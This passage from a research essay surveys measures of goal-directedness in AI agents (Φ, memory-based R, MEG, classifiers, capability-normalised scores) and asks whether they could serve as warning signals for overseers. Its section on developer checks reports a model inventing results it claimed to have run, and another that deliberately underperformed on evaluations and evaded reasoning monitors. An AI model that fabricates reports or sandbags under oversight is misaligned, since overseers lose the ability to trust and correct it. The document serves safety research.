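| Clock | No | 0 | 2 bits | 0, or positive if rewired | 0 |
| Feedforward planner | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 bits |

R, A* and Φ are all zero for the mouse and the planner, the two systems that have goals, so an alarm based on R or A* would miss both. The R alarm would also go off falsely for the weather program, and the A* alarm would do so for both the weather program and the clock.

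The clock's Φ depends on the order of its two-digit codes, which doesn't matter to someone reading the clock. When it counts 00, 01, 10, 11, the second digit flips at every step and the first never affects it, so exact Φ is zero. If it runs through 00, 01, 11, 10, each digit depends on the other, and Φ is positive. The simpler formula from the maze study gives 1 bit for the first clock and 2 bits for the second.

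Sensor-to-motor information, the one-step predictive information between what an agent senses and what it does next, sorts these four systems correctly, but this result depends on when they act. The weather program would score 2 bits if it printed its forecast as soon as it read the barometer. The agent that had to remember which side the food was on scored zero, even though it pursued a goal.

The mouse and the planner are arguably unrealistically easy cases. An agent that pursues something over days, in a world it can see only in part, has to remember hidden facts, so its R would be above zero. In such a task, an R near zero for some fact would be good evidence that the agent isn't relying on its memory of that fact. R might therefore help to rule out certain kinds of pursuit, although it couldn't confirm any. Even this use requires a clear boundary between sensors and memory, which a language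 model with its whole transcript in view does not have.

The same defence is weaker for Φ. A planner with internal feedback might score well above zero, but by the unfolding argument, a feedforward network, whose Φ is zero, can produce the same choices within any fixed time limit.

### When the body and the environment do the work

The four systems don't cover the possibility that a measure moves in the wrong direction as an agent gets better at reaching its goal. Carlotta Langer and Nihat Ay have studied how this can happen to integration. *How Morphological Computation Shapes Integrated Information in Embodied Agents* points out that earlier measures of integrated information covered only the controller, even in agents with bodies. The paper therefore also measures morphological computation, which is the work the controller is spared because of how the body and environment interact. For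 instance, a hand with soft fingers can close around a cup without the controller calculating where each finger should go.

*Information Integration in Embodied Systems* (Langer, 2024) studies simple simulated agents that have to avoid touching the walls of a racetrack. Langer optimised their behaviour with an algorithm, then compared twelve measures of the information flowing among body, controller and environment. The more the agents used their interaction with the environment (morphological computation), the less integration their controllers needed.

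Langer found this result problematic because it seems to imply that agents well suited to their surroundings have little use for a brain. The proposed solution is learning. In further experiments, the agents had to learn an internal model that predicted what they would sense next. Learning an accurate model required a more complex controller, but a better model let the agents rely more on body and environment for control, which reduced the controller complexity they needed. Langer and Ay (2022), in *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity*, likewise conclude that learning requires a more complex controller, which can then improve the interaction between body and environment.

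If this holds more widely, integration might rise while an agent is learning to reach a goal and fall once it has learned. An alarm with a fixed threshold would then go off while the agent was still learning and stop once it became proficient. The falling Φ of the evolved light-seeking vehicles fits the later part of this pattern. Autonomy measures have a similar weakness, since the grid-world agent's unique information was zero under the optimal policy when food rarely vanished.

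All of this evidence comes from very small agents, but language models can also pass work to their surroundings. An agent looking for a password in 1,000 files could read them one by one and keep track of its progress, or it could write a short script and wait. The second approach is a more effective way to pursue the same goal, and it probably requires less work from the network.

### Measures that start from a goal

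MacDermott and colleagues have tried to measure goal-directedness itself. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much assuming a goal improves those predictions.

To compute it, one writes the candidate goal as a utility function, which gives a number to every outcome. One then needs a prediction of how an agent with this goal would act, without assuming that it is perfectly competent. For a single decision, the predicted probability of each action is proportional to

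e^(β × expected utility of the action),

where β sets the level of competence. At β = 0 the actions are random, and as β grows the best action becomes certain. MEG is the average of

log(predicted probability of the chosen action) − log(1/number of options),

with β set to whatever value predicts the agent best. For a series of decisions, one adds up the terms, and the utility of an action includes what can follow from it.

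Suppose a less reliable mouse walks towards the cheese 80% of the time, and cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The best prediction uses β = ln 2, which gives "towards" a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so MEG is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. A mouse that always walks away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because MEG measures how unlikely a result is to be an accident, regardless of whether the result is good.

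In this example, MEG happens to equal the sensor-to-motor information, which is also 0.28 bits for the unreliable mouse. But if the cheese is always on the left, a mouse that always goes left has zero sensor-to-motor information, because nothing varies. Its MEG is still 1 bit, because it could have gone right. MEG can therefore detect a goal even when neither the goal nor the world changes, which no measure of shared information can do.

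MEG's scores for the other toy systems are sensible too. The planner scores 3 bits. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero for outcomes a system can't affect, so the clock and the weather program score zero for any goal about the outside world. But the weather program scores 2 bits if the outcome is whether its forecast matches the weather, so MEG depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers.

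When the goal is unknown, one can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tested both the known-goal and unknown-goal versions in a 4 × 10 grid with a cliff, a target square and wind that sometimes blew the agent off course. Both scores fell as they made the agent act at random more often. When they widened the target from one square to four, the score for the true goal fell because more policies did well by accident. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, so its behaviour fit the goal of reaching only those squares.

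MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of MEG. Computing it requires running different policies in the agent's environment, which may be intractable in large environments. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different places, which makes checkpoints hard to compare. Any deterministic policy is also maximally goal-directed with respect to its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it writes would reveal very little.

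The paper leaves for future work the application of MEG to utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input, which would bring the measure closer to R. But the problem with a model's own text could return, because a language model's activations at the next step reveal which token it has just written. A flexible enough utility function of those activations could therefore reward any behaviour.

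Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their most persuasive objection is that the same behaviour can fit several goals, some more specific than others. A tennis player's behaviour may fit "win the match" and "win by a wide margin" equally well, and a mouse may want this cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The widened target in the cliff experiment shows the same ambiguity. They also point out that the calculation becomes intractable when agents respond to one another, since each agent's best action depends on its beliefs about the others. This problem applies to language-model agents that work with people and other agents.

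They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. That may be enough for a warning signal. If a researcher applies the same model to every checkpoint and a higher score reliably predicts that an agent will persist when circumstances change, it doesn't matter much whether the score is objective in a deeper sense.

### Classifiers and unused capabilities

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid naming a goal by comparing ways in which a policy could have arisen. One way is to choose a policy at random. Another is to choose a reward function at random and find a nearly optimal policy for it. A third does the same with a sparse reward function, which gives reward in only a few situations and so favours policies that look further ahead. The goal-directedness of a policy is then

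G = (probability of the policy under the more goal-directed method) / (probability under the less goal-directed method).

If the two methods are equally common, a classifier can estimate this ratio. For example, when the classifier gives a policy an 80% chance of having come from the more goal-directed method, the estimate is G = 0.8/0.2 = 4.

Xu and Rivera first used 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. They found optimal policies for half of the environments and gave the other half random policies. The most useful clue for telling the two kinds of policy apart was whether a policy stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it could reach. Optimal policies tended to stay in the same state less and to have more states within reach.

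For language models, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on school mathematics problems in two ways. The dense version learned from every token in each text, and the sparse version learned from a single random token. A classifier trained on the two models' activations could also tell dense from sparse models fine-tuned on a different set of problems. It placed a model trained on ten tokens per text between the dense and sparse models.

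This shows that the classifier detected something that carries over between datasets, but it probably wasn't goal-directedness. Both versions learned to predict text, and neither received a reward for achieving an outcome. The sparse version also received much less training signal, so the classifier may have detected how far fine-tuning had changed the network. This would also explain why the ten-token model fell in the middle. Training a dense version on fewer texts, so that both versions learn from the same number of tokens, would help to separate the explanations. Xu and Rivera describe the evidence as preliminary and say that it is hard to establish which systems are goal-directed.

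Neither MEG nor the classifier distinguishes an agent that doesn't pursue a goal from one that isn't able to. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this by comparing a model's performance with what its own capabilities should allow:

GD = (actual − random)/(best possible with its capabilities − random).

One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm high, and the model can measure them any number of times, but each measurement is noisy. A separate test asks the model only to estimate the height of one block, which shows how accurately it can measure. A simulation then calculates how tall its towers should be with that accuracy. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm and the model's own 16.5 cm, then GD = (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

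Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four such tasks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task, and context length did not explain the decline. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property.

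This is the most convincing of the direct measures because it separates willingness from skill. But it has a serious gap as a warning because, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, it covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that had acquired another goal might put less effort into the prompted one and get a lower score. They suggest that training for brevity could have this effect, so a low score may sometimes indicate a competing goal. The method also needs tasks that divide neatly into subtasks, and the researchers could not test reasoning models systematically because these models often invented the environment's replies. They also warn that developers could train models to raise the score.

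### Maps and plans inside a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues), the closest 2026 successor, combines behavioural tests with probes. The language model GPT-OSS-20B navigated grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, each given in full as text in the prompt. It made more mistakes in larger grids and in those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

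The model always succeeded when it had to fetch a key to open a door. But it also picked up a key in 17% of runs when there was no door, and 75% of its suboptimal moves in those runs took it towards the key. Someone using a purely behavioural measure might conclude that the model wanted keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model picked up an association from its training data, since keys usually mean progress in games.

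They then trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. A small neural network was right about 70% of the time and placed the target within two squares of its true position on average. A linear probe reached only 39% on the grids where the neural network did best. Of the model's moves that were wrong for the real grid, 58% were right for the decoded grid. Some failures may therefore come from an imprecise internal map rather than the lack of a goal. It would be useful to repeat the test with maps decoded from other grids, because two of the four moves in an open grid usually bring the agent closer to any given target, so even an unrelated map would make many wrong moves look right.

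The most relevant finding for a warning signal is that the probe's accuracy on the map fell from 75% before the model's written reasoning to 60% after it. Over the same period, the accuracy of a different probe, which predicted the model's next move, rose from 42% to 66%. So the usable information about the world, the practical substitute for R, was lower just before the model acted. Researchers who measured only at that moment could mistake an agent with a settled plan for one that had lost track of its target.

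It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probes read. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the target had moved. This affected the model's choices only when they replaced all layers at once, and only at certain tokens. Changing a single layer at the tokens where the probes worked had no effect.

### What developers check now

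AI companies publish system cards, which describe the tests a model went through before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, does not mention R, predictive information, Φ or any closely related measure in its summary or table of contents. Neither does the safety overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same month.

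Anthropic relies mainly on behaviour. Its automated audit ran about 4,100 investigations on each model, looking for conduct such as deception or attempts to get out of a restricted environment. It also examines internal states with a natural language autoencoder, which takes the activation at one token and writes a description of it. Another Claude model then searches for places where the description doesn't match what the first model wrote. In one case, the model wrote that its new game strategy had won "in my runs", although it had no way to run anything. The descriptions of its activations indicated that it was inventing the results.

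An overseer can learn from such a description what the information is about. If they knew only that R had risen by half a bit, they would still have to find out what the added information was about and whether it mattered. But Anthropic applied the method to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. Used this way, the method helps explain suspicious behaviour but doesn't give advance warning of it.

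OpenAI monitors the written reasoning of its models, and reports that this reasoning became less informative with GPT-6 Astra. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI concludes that it is important to have auditing methods that go beyond reading the reasoning. An internal signal that takes little compute to measure would therefore be useful, if it worked.

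### A study that could decide the matter

The existing evidence can't settle the question because goal-directedness and skill nearly always rose together. A better study would start from one trained network and produce many variants with the same skills but different degrees of persistence. For example, every variant might be able to find a key, open a door and walk to a marked square. Some training episodes would reward reaching a final target by any route, while the rest would reward carrying out a fixed list of the same actions, whether or not they led to the target. Researchers could vary the share of target-reaching episodes from zero to 100% and keep only variants that do equally well on each skill when tested separately, as in the method of Everitt and colleagues.

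Researchers would also need an independent test of which variants are goal-directed. After an agent has set out, they could move the target, block the usual route or put a useless key nearby. The agent's persistence score would be the proportion of these trials in which it still reached the target. They should calculate the information measures from recordings of other trials, or the measures might only reflect the agent's reactions to the changes.

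The four toy systems suggest some controls. One network should only predict what happens next in recordings of the agents, and another should contain a counter that affects nothing else. Some agents should see the whole grid and others only a small part of it. Researchers should run each network on a shared set of recorded observations as well as on its own, since agents that behave differently produce different data.

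Before training begins, researchers should publish which sensors, memory, facts about the world, time step, and bins or probes they will use, and when in each episode they will measure. They should also state whether they expect each measure to rise or fall. Otherwise, they could interpret a rise in Φ as evidence of learning or a fall as evidence of mastery.

To be useful as a warning, the measures would have to predict the persistence scores of networks left out of the analysis, preferably including some with a different design. Their predictions would also have to be better than those from simple baselines, such as training loss, average reward, episode length and the accuracy of an ordinary probe for the target's location. The sample size for this test is the number of separately trained networks, not the number of time steps. With ten networks, the true correlation needs to be about 0.8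 for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, while with 40 networks about 0.43 is enough.

To test whether a measure gives advance warning, the researchers could compute it and the persistence score at every checkpoint. They would then count how often the measure rose first, and how often it rose without any later increase in persistence. Finally, they could retrain some of the persistent agents with a penalty on the measure. If the measure fell but the agents still found ways around blocked routes, developers could not safely use it in training.

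R has the best chance of passing, at least in partly hidden environments, because conditional probing is computationally feasible and an agent there needs to remember where its target is. The hardest baseline for R to beat is the probe for the target's location. If that probe predicts persistence as well as R does, subtracting what the sensors show doesn't improve the warning.
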